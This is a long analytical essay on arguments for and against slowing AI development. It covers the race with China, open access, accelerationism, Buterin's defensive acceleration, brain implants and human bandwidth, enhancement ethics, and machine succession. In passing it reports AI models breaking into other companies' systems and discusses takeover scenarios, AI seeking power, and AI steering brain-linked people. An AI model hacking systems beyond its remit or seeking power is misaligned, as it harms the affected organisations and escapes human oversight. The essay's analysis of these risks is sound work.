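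Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use, because they can learn most about safety by studying the real system. He warns that an earlier pause could backfire if chips and methods kept improving, because AI might then leap ahead when the pause ended. This only partly supports Andreessen, who opposes any deceleration, including the one Bostrom wants at the most dangerous moment. A company could also find it hard to stop at that moment if a rival was a few weeks behind.

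### The race with China

Trump opposes slowing down AI because he says China would not slow down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, he blamed "negative" forces for AI safety warnings, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026). He also predicted that AI would bring "more good than bad", according to Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026). The next day he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later he still insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump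 scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but the question helps their case, since people whose warnings go against their own interests are more likely to be sincere. Alternatively, the rules would not bankrupt them and might protect them from smaller competitors.

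Vice President JD Vance has made the argument about China more carefully. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". That May, a *New York Times* interviewer asked him whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might keep going and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

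Winning the race would be worthless if the winner could not control what it had built. Sam Altman made this point to Trump's supporters when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Suppose slowing down would cut the chance of losing control from 10 to 5 per cent, but raise China's chance of getting superintelligence first by 30 percentage points. Slowing down would still be better unless a Chinese victory was at least a sixth as bad as losing control.

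Vance's side can reply that China might be more careless. If a Chinese project had a 20 per cent chance of losing control instead of 5 per cent, the extra 30 points would add 4.5 points of risk and cancel nearly all the benefit. The race argument is strongest when China is close behind and much less careful, but Trump offers no evidence in his posts about how careful Chinese developers are.

His government's actions don't fit the argument well either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Within weeks of calling the danger a hoax, he agreed to hold talks with China about AI's risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable, because they had already restricted or delayed leading models twice that summer for fear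 of cyberattacks.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is Trump's main ally among technology leaders on this question. During a podcast interview on 14 September, Huang took a call from the president, put him on speaker, and agreed with him that there was too much alarm about AI. In January, he complained on another podcast that talk of doom discourages people from investing in work that would make AI safer. He has also argued that China should be able to buy American chips, so that its developers depend on American technology. Nvidia benefits from all these positions because it sells chips to nearly every company competing to develop AI.

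Huang is right that better technology often removes dangers. A driverless car that recognises pedestrians more reliably will hit fewer of them. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so only because they were so capable. More investment makes AI safer when the danger comes from mistakes, but it can make AI more dangerous when a model competently pursues the wrong goal.

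### Restriction concentrates power

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence. More than a thousand AI workers had just asked for tools to pace frontier AI development, and Semafor reported his article as a disagreement with them. Two weeks later he published a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone because people have conflicting values. He wants people and institutions with competing interests to keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy.

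To illustrate this, he said that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, he argued, courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

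The worry about concentration is reasonable. Demis Hassabis, Altman and Amodei proposed regulation in the summer of 2026. Axios points out that their companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups do not.

Equal access does not produce a balance in every field. In court, both lawyers argue before the same judge, whereas an engineered virus can kill people. Even Kurzweil conceded that defences against engineered viruses are less reliable than defences against computer viruses. Zuckerberg replies that the police and the army will have more computing power than criminals, and that few people have made such weapons although the methods have existed for decades. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) notes that he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate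 on biological risks. But attacks may have been rare because few people had the necessary skill, and a superintelligent assistant would supply it.

Access would be unequal under Meta's own plan. Meta would offer everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, so the richer side in a lawsuit could still buy better legal help. Meta would also own the computers running billions of people's assistants.

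Zuckerberg can answer the last objection by letting people download models and run them elsewhere. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta must be careful about which models it released this way (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). By August 2026 Meta was releasing some again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that these would be the largest American models of their kind, and that Meta's independent board would check whether releases met safety criteria. The board would have to make the right decision before each release, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

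Platformer argues that Zuckerberg should worry about people losing control of AI instead of someone monopolising it. He lists human control among his concerns, but he proposes to protect it with the same balance of power. That works only if the AI systems obey their owners. A billion assistants that one company trained alike could share the same fault, and then they would not check one another. The danger was already real for Meta, as Fortune (2026) reports that one of its models had hacked another company days before he published the longer essay.

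Zuckerberg's argument is also mainly about distribution. A government could slow the training of new models and still let everyone use the existing ones. He has good reasons to oppose a system in which only three companies hold licences, but those reasons don't apply to a limit on training that binds Meta and its rivals equally.

### Stagnation as the greater danger

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, believes that progress outside computing has slowed badly since about 1970. In *The End of the Future*, a 2011 essay for *National Review*, he pointed out that travel had been getting faster for centuries until airlines retired the supersonic Concorde. He fears that without growth, politics becomes a fight in which one group can gain only what another loses.

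Economic statistics give him some support. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, estimates that American productivity, after allowing for additional machinery and education, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.64 per cent a year over the following four decades. Over fifty years, the earlier rate would multiply productivity by more than 2.5, and the later rate by less than 1.4.

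In June 2025 Thiel told the *New York Times* that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that it might not be enough to end the stagnation. He still wanted to go ahead because he saw almost nothing else happening. He also warned that a tyrant could take over the world by promising to protect people from disasters such as nuclear war or dangerous AI. Kurzweil similarly feared that a broad ban on technology would require a police state.

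Extinction is worse than stagnation because a stagnant society can start growing again. Thiel would answer that stagnation could also become permanent if a world government stopped research everywhere, and that poorer, angrier countries with nuclear weapons might destroy themselves anyway. This is a serious argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but a much weaker one against delaying the training of the largest AI models by a year or two, since people could still build reactors, faster aircraft and new medicines in the meantime. His estimate of AI's importance is also out of date, because he made it before AI did most of the programming at a company like Anthropic. If AI matters much more than the internet did, it may well end the stagnation, but it is also more dangerous than he assumed.

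### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen begins his list of "patron saints" with two anonymous accounts, BasedBeffJezos and bayeslord, whose owners helped start effective accelerationism in 2022. The name, which supporters shorten to e/acc, is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the person behind BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a chip company.

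Verdon and his allies base their view on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They argue that matter tends to organise itself into structures that are better at capturing and using energy, and that life, markets and AI are successive results of this tendency. They want people to help this process along by building more intelligence and using far more energy, and they don't much mind whether that intelligence is biological. They distrust any central authority that tries to steer the process.

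Even if the physics is right, it does not show that the result is good. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but that is not a reason to start more fires. Supporters can reply that societies that refuse to grow will lose to those that grow. That may be true, but it is the race argument again, which does not depend on thermodynamics.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delay usually costs lives. But he made an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people, and he put the chance that it would kill everyone at about 10 per cent. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people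 and taking more care with the rest. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he shares Zuckerberg's fear of a few people controlling AI.

Buterin had in mind defences such as air filters and rapid vaccines against disease, software that programmers can prove free of certain faults, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. Such defences do not have to be perfect, although Bill Joy had feared they would. Suppose each person who catches a disease infects three others. If cleaner indoor air halves that number and fast testing cuts it by another 40 per cent, each patient infects 0.9 people on average, and the outbreak dies out even though both measures let some infections through. Both also work against new diseases.

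Protective and dangerous technologies are often hard to separate. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal break in, and vaccine research can teach people how viruses spread. Buterin's approach works best for technologies like air filters, which are almost useless to an attacker. Governments can speed up work on such technologies without settling any argument about AI.

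It is less clear that such defences would hold against a superintelligence. Buterin addressed this in July 2025 in a reply to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which an AI takes over and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objected that *AI 2027* has the leading AI improve enormously while everyone else's defences stay much the same. If AI could cure most diseases by then, he argued, people would also have much better protection against new ones. His objection assumes that people install the defences in time. Fitting filters in every school and office takes years, so defensive acceleration would work better if AI advanced more slowly.

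Buterin accepted this in part. In January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for the damage their AI does. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies would have to approve every chip or none, so they could not favour one company or country. By the earlier calculation, a two-year halt would be worth it for people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, less than a sixth of the risk Buterin had estimated.

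## Human enhancement and merging with machines

People could also try to keep control of AI by enhancing their own abilities. Vitalik Buterin suggested this in the essay that introduced defensive acceleration, where he hoped that brain-computer interfaces would give people a real say in a superintelligent world. These interfaces turn nerve cell activity into commands for a computer, and some also send signals back to the brain. Elon Musk, Ray Kurzweil and Sam Altman want something similar, and each has founded or advises a company developing such interfaces.

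### Healing and enhancement

Even in ordinary medicine, it is hard to separate healing people from raising their abilities beyond the healthy normal range. A measles vaccine gives a healthy child resistance she would not otherwise have, so on a literal reading it is an enhancement. Hardly anyone calls it that, because its purpose is to keep her healthy. But by that standard, a drug that slowed ageing would also count as medicine, since it would help prevent cancer and dementia, even if people took it to live to 150.

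An implant that restores speech to someone with motor neurone disease is a treatment. The same implant is an enhancement if a healthy person uses it to dictate messages without moving her lips. A law therefore cannot separate treatment from enhancement by permitting some devices and banning others. It would have to control who receives them, which is difficult because doctors in many countries are allowed to use an approved product for purposes the regulator never considered.

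Gene editing raises the same problem. Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells, which is clearly healing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls were not ill, so the edit resembled a vaccine, but nobody had shown it was safe, and the girls might pass it on to their children. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

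Nobody can yet edit genes to raise intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Suppose it became possible, and two children both scored 85 on a test where the average is 100, one because of a genetic disorder and the other because of the ordinary mix of genes she inherited. Raising their scores to 100 would benefit both children equally, but it would be healing only for the first. The second child has no illness, and the change would not strictly be enhancement either, because 100 is only average.

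The distinction between treatment and enhancement still helps in weighing risks. If brain surgery seriously harmed one patient in fifty, a person who could not speak might reasonably accept the danger, but someone who only wanted to type faster probably should not.

### Kurzweil, Musk and Hawking

Kurzweil both predicts and recommends merging with machines. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he proposed putting tiny robots into the brain without surgery. They would communicate wirelessly with neurons and the internet, and add trillions of connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion or so. He told Science Friday that at the singularity people could shift their awareness between their own brains and the cloud. TED Radio Hour's *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025) takes its title from his view.

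Musk recommends merging with machines to anyone who wants it. Presenting Neuralink's work in July 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough brain interface would let them "go along for the ride", according to VICE. He stressed that the interface would not be mandatory. Euronews (2019) reports that he named the main technical hurdle as bandwidth, the rate at which people and computers exchange information. CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People* (2020) reports that he said in 2020 the technology would help put the future under the "combined will of the people of Earth". Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him comparing people's possible fate with that of gorillas, which humans, being more intelligent, have pushed into small corners of the world. By June 2026 he was reportedly promising "superhuman cybernetic abilities",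 according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026).

Hawking's best-known statement on enhancement is a mostly pessimistic prediction in his 2018 book. He expected people to learn during this century how to edit intelligence and aggression. He thought gene editing would at first be limited to "the repair of genetic defects" (quoted in ScienceAlert). He predicted that governments would pass laws against going further, but that some people would give in to the temptation to improve memory, resistance to disease and lifespan. Stanley-Becker (2018), in *Stephen Hawking feared race of ‘superhumans’ able to manipulate their own DNA*, reports that Hawking worried about the wealthy keeping this power for themselves.

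Hawking had made this prediction before, in a lecture that Arrison reproduces in *Stephen Hawking on humans redesigning themselves*. He said that unimproved humans would be unable to compete, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". But he was not wholly against the change. The World Economic Forum quotes his remark in the book that there is no time to wait for Darwinian evolution to make people more intelligent and better natured.

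Hawking did recommend brain implants. In September 2001 several newspapers reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to stay ahead of computers. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published his original words. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be slow because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. That is twelve doublings in 18 years, or growth by a factor of about 4,000. He concluded that people "urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain" so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. He gave the same answer to Highfield (2001) in the *Daily Telegraph* a month later.

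Kurzweil agreed about the connections and called genetic engineering through reproduction "absurdly slow". He was right about the timing, because a child whose parents edited her genes in 2001 would have been 25 in 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

### Altman and "the merge"

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that people and machines had already begun to merge. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, and that algorithms no single person understands shape what they feel and think. He expected the process to become much stranger. People might put electrodes in their brains, or all "become really close friends with a chatbot".

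He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between any two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. In the alternative he described, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that making friends with a chatbot is not merging. The objection is fair, because friends are still two separate beings, even if they want the same thing. Altman's essay also treats the merge as probably unstoppable, yet asks the whole world to coordinate over it. FAI's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who write about passing human limits tend to describe it as both a contest and a fate. Altman's request for coordination makes sense only if people can still choose what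 kind of merge happens.

By January 2026 Altman had his own brain-interface company, Merge Labs, and OpenAI had invested in it. The blogger dataojitori (2026), in *The Merge is a Business Plan*, suspects that Altman cares less about the hardware than about having OpenAI supply the AI on every such device. This is a guess about his motives, but anyone who relied on a company's model for part of their thinking would be in a weak position if the company raised the price or changed the model.

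In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay on merging with machines. The two are compatible if merging counts as augmentation, but in the essay Altman also expected humans to design their own descendants, and few people would call such descendants "tools".

### The argument that merging makes AI safer

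The idea that merging would protect people is older than any of these companies. In Edge's *WHAT IS TODAY'S MOST IMPORTANT UNREPORTED STORY?* (2000), one contributor predicted that people who were part machine would stay a step ahead of pure robots, so nobody would need to worry about robots taking over. Musk's version of the argument has five premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
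2. People will then lose their influence, even over a friendly AI, unless they can exchange information with it much faster.
3. Brain interfaces can make the exchange much faster.
4. A person who merges with an AI will keep her own goals and decide what the combined system does.
5. Enough people can merge before somebody builds an AI that nobody controls.

Musk defended the second premise in September 2026, saying that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, according to the Chinese business site 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). A faster link would help someone explain a complicated wish or check more of a machine's work. But control can require very little information. A passenger who pulls a train's emergency cord sends a single yes-or-no signal, and the train stops because engineers connected the cord to the brakes.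 If an AI has the wrong goal and can ignore its owner, giving it orders faster doesn't help.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A link that carries thoughts out of the brain may also carry signals in, as Kurzweil wants it to. Altman wrote in his essay that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms pushed him to do, and they could reach him only through a screen. An AI with bad goals and a direct connection to someone's brain could influence that person far more, and the person might mistake the AI's goals for their own.

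Altman's reason for merging does not depend on speed, but it has a similar gap. Humans are all one species and have still fought wars over land that only one side could have. Merged people would disagree with one another and with everyone who refused to merge. Altman wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but joining brains to computers does not by itself make people care about one another.

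The fifth premise is about timing. If AI becomes smarter than any human as early as 2027, as Musk expects, probably only a tiny number of trial patients will have implants by then. Anyone who relies on merging for safety therefore has a strong reason to want AI slowed down until the implants are ready.

### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

Musk says that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that exchanges trillions of bits per second. He made the comparison in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported, and he repeated it in September 2026. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Musk puts the human peak at about 100 bits per second. He estimates that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, according to Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*. That average is so low partly because people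 spend most of the day not communicating, and an implant would not give them more to say.

Two biologists at the California Institute of Technology tested the idea that fingers and mouths hold the brain back. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and found that people typically process about 10 bits per second. For a fast typist, the calculation is

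2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

If slow fingers were the problem, people should take in information much faster than they act on it. Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests offer a test, because competitors study the cube before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a competitor has to absorb 65 bits. One record-holder absorbed them in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, which is close to the typist's output rate.

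Some activities are faster. Zheng and Meister list 39 bits per second for speech and up to 45 for reading, but these figures depend on how much of a language's predictability the researcher subtracts. By the method they used for typing, comfortable narration in English carries about 13 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle puts the limit below 50 across many tasks. He works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to prefer a high number, but his is still only half of Musk's.

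Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone. They call his belief "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them were waiting to get out, even though they come one at a time.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they do not rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings in the brain. Nobody knows how large such a stream would be. But a device that read it would also pick up words the person was only considering and movements she had decided against. She would have to take time to confirm which ones she meant, or the device would act on things she had never decided to do.

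Even if Musk is right and an implant makes people a thousand times faster than his estimate of their peak, they would communicate at 100,000 bits per second. An AI communicating at a trillion bits per second would still be ten million times faster, so for the AI, talking to people would still be like talking to a tree, in Musk's comparison.

Better AI also reduces how much people need to communicate. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman whose robot predicts her likely requests, so she can get a sip of beer by saying three words. Someone who shares a lot of background knowledge with a capable assistant can direct it with short instructions, without surgery.

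### What would the human part add?

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even with brain links, people would keep pace with AI only until about the middle of the century. After that, a hybrid brain would become "99.999…%" non-biological, a figure he took from Hans Moravec, and the biological portion would be "pretty trivial". If the two parts start out equally powerful and the machine part doubles in power every year, the biological part supplies about 0.1% of the total after ten years and less than 0.001% after seventeen.

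Chess went through something like this. For some years after computers overtook the best human players, a person working with a program could beat the program alone. But the programs kept improving, and eventually a player who overruled one was usually making a mistake.

The human part could still choose the goals, since a few bits per second are enough to say yes or no to a plan. But competition would discourage this. If one merged trader waits a second for her biological brain to approve each deal and another lets the machine decide in a thousandth of a second, the second trader will get the best deals. People who insisted on deciding for themselves would lose business to people who did not, so the human parts might all survive but have very little left to decide.

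Kurzweil argues that machine intelligence comes from human civilisation and is therefore the next step in its evolution, not a rival to it. He believed people could make it reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". That would require solving the alignment problem, and if it were solved, people would be safe whether or not they merged with machines. Philosophers disagree about whether someone whose brain was almost all machine would still be the same person, and they often discuss this by imagining her neurons being gradually replaced.

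### What brain implants do in 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE*, describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it, and he plays chess and video games that way.

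*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the number of Neuralink recipients at roughly a dozen in September 2026. That is probably too low, because the company had counted 21 people in its trials in January. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists one active trial for controlling a computer or robotic arm and another for turning the thoughts of people with severe speech impairment into words. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that the speech implant can use a recording of the patient's voice from before the illness. Other groups have built similar systems, and *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) notes that some people use them at home, at speeds approaching natural conversation.

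Restoring sight has been harder. In 2024 Zheng and Meister wrote that every patient with a retinal implant was still legally blind, and that the main companies had gone out of business. Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that another company, Science Corp, won permission in 2026 to sell a sight-restoring eye implant in Europe. Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye by sending a camera's signals straight to the visual cortex, where they produce spots of light. On 3 December 2026 Musk said the first human operation was imminent, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has given the device a designation that speeds up its review, but has not approved it.

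The table compares communication rates. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* provides the figures for the mouse and for Brainfingers, an interface that needs no surgery. The other figures are based on Zheng and Meister.

| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 |
| Pointing with a mouse in the same tests | 4.8–6.4 |
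| Implant that decodes intended handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech, 62 words a minute | About 5 |
| Fast typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |

Neuralink reported a higher rate for Arbaugh, 8 bits per second in a cursor game in 2024. Rates will probably rise, since Jiang expects extra electrodes to make decoding more accurate and movements smoother. For someone who cannot speak, 5 bits per second instead of almost none is a large gain, but a good typist communicates twice as fast, so a healthy person would have little reason to get brain surgery for that speed.

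To enhance healthy people, an implant would have to work much better than a mouse or speech. Musk predicted in August 2024 that a Neuralink user would outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two because of faster reactions. A signal that does not travel down an arm could well save a fraction of a second. Faster reactions would help someone win games, but they would not help anyone understand or supervise an AI.

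Loading skills into the brain is further away still. In Jiang's example, a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. The learner would still have to practise, although stimulation might help her learn faster.

Kurzweil's surgery-free link is also at an early stage. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale particles that a magnetic cap would control inside the brain. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap on display was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil had recommended wireless links of this general kind 25 years earlier.

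### Equality

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that enhancement threatens the basis of equal rights. In his view, democracies treat people as equals despite great differences in talent, looks and wealth because they share a human essence, which he called "Factor X". He feared that if some families could buy greater intelligence for their children, the enhanced might claim greater rights as well. That concern would also apply to Hawking's superhumans. Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology, permitting its use for healing and restricting its use for enhancement.

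Musk hopes to avoid this by making implants widely available, and speaks of a "democratization of intelligence". Wide access would remove one kind of unfairness but could create pressure on everyone to have the operation. The *Edge* contributor of 2000 expected schools to ban brain implants from university entrance tests at first and later make them virtually compulsory. If every applicant to a university with a thousand places got an implant, they would all have undergone brain surgery without increasing the number admitted. A treatment that prevented dementia would be different, because one person's healthy memory doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage.

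Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replied to Fukuyama and other critics of enhancement. Bostrom distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a quality of excellence or nobility that people have in different degrees. He argued that societies have repeatedly extended full moral status to people they once excluded, and could recognise both enhanced and unenhanced people in the same way. He also suggested that enhancement might help people develop dignity in the second sense.

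Bostrom is right that equal status does not require equal ability. A Nobel laureate and a person with a severe learning disability each have one vote. But Hawking predicted that unimproved people would become unimportant, and they could keep every legal right while losing their jobs and influence. Bostrom's distinction does not address that loss of power. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* also criticises his account of excellence, complaining that he used the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's work on dignity to defend enhancement but did not confront the passages in which Kolnai warned against such a future.

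### Giftedness

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks enhancement would be troubling even if it were safe and free for everyone. In his 2004 essay *The Case against Perfection*, which he later expanded into a book, he objected to the wish to master nature, especially when parents try to design their children. He thinks that not choosing a child's talents teaches parents to accept people they did not select.

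He also expected enhancement to weaken solidarity. Successful people who see their talents as partly luck have a reason to share what they earn with the less lucky. If everyone could choose their abilities, the successful might think they deserved all their wealth and blame the poor for failing to improve themselves.

In a 2005 paper, Bostrom answers a similar appeal to giftedness by the bioethicist Leon Kass, pointing out that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that people are right to refuse them. Sandel can accept this, because he supports medicine and objects only to going beyond it. Catholic teaching, which also regards life as a gift, makes a comparable distinction on religious grounds. Sandel's position therefore depends on separating healing from enhancement, even in awkward cases such as the child with no disorder who scores 85.

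His argument is most persuasive about children, who cannot consent to an edit made before birth or have it removed later. An adult who chooses a brain implant is altering only herself, and a surgeon may be able to take it out. Her choice could still pressure colleagues who have to compete with her.

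## Whether machines should succeed humanity

Musk and Kurzweil want brain implants to help people keep up with machines. Some technologists instead expect machines to replace humanity, and a few welcome it. Their debates often confuse three claims: that machines will replace people, that people could not prevent it, and that it would be good. Any of these can be true without the others. Everyone alive in 1900 was going to die and nobody could prevent it, but that did not make their deaths good. Someone who would welcome replacement may still worry that governments will stop it.

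### Machines as descendants

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is the classic statement of the prediction that machines will succeed humanity. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, he foresees a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec meant the word "progeny" seriously. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) described two kinds of inheritance, genes passed on through DNA and culture passed on through example, speech and writing. Culture changes much faster, and engineers were rediscovering in years techniques that biological evolution had taken millions of years to find. An intelligent machine would inherit human culture without human genes, so he counted it as humanity's child.

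He estimated that matching a brain would take ten trillion instructions per second, about a million times what a desktop computer could then do. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected personal computers to reach that level in forty years, by 2029. Kurzweil later predicted human-level AI for the same year.

Moravec found the thought of machines upstaging people "disappointing" and hoped people could keep up by moving their minds into machines. He thought genetic engineering would not be enough, because even a redesigned human would have a brain of neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. He wrote that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in such a body.

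### Could people prevent it?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
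2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries have sometimes cooperated without a world government. Under a 1987 treaty, they stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. AI is a harder case because it is worth far more than those chemicals, but the lack of a world government does not make a lasting agreement impossible.

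The last step does not hold among people, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. Even then, an AI would gain power only if it sought power or people kept giving it power. Hawking's argument about loss of control gives a reason to expect that an AI would seek power, and commercial competition gives a reason to expect that people would keep handing it over.

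Sutton's conclusion also leaves open when succession will happen and what form it will take. He says it will come "over time", so people might still decide whether it happens in twenty years or a thousand. He predicts that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans" but does not say which to expect, and a world run by people with better brains is very different from a world without people.

Elon Musk has moved closer to believing that people cannot prevent succession. Like Altman, he has compared humanity to a bootloader, and Arena Magazine traces the comparison to two posts. On 3 August 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that it was increasingly probable that they were. On 2 April 2025 he left out the hope and wrote only that this "increasingly appears" to be so. In July 2026 he said that people would no longer be in control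 in ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

He has not said that people should disappear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that at the OpenAI trial he compared AI to a very clever child whom parents cannot control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good. In another interview, he called himself "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". But he also said it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future as long as it "ideally" included human intelligence, wording that makes human survival a preference rather than a condition. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, a hostile account, quotes a 2024 remark in which he gave biological intelligence a role as "a backstop" in case silicon proved fragile.

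### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Google co-founder Larry Page is the best-known person said to welcome machines succeeding humanity, but the public knows his view only through other people's accounts of what he said at a party.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) writes that Musk and his wife hosted the party in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Tegmark, who was there, says Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and was almost certain that things would go well if people let digital minds be free. Page also argued that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who treats other forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon.

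Other accounts differ on when this happened and what Page said. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and links it to his attempt, at the end of that year, to stop Google from buying DeepMind. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it cannot have prompted that attempt. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), whose sources included two of the guests, supports the 2015 date. It reports that Page expected that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. The two men had also argued about AI late at night at Page's house, so people may have combined several conversations into one.

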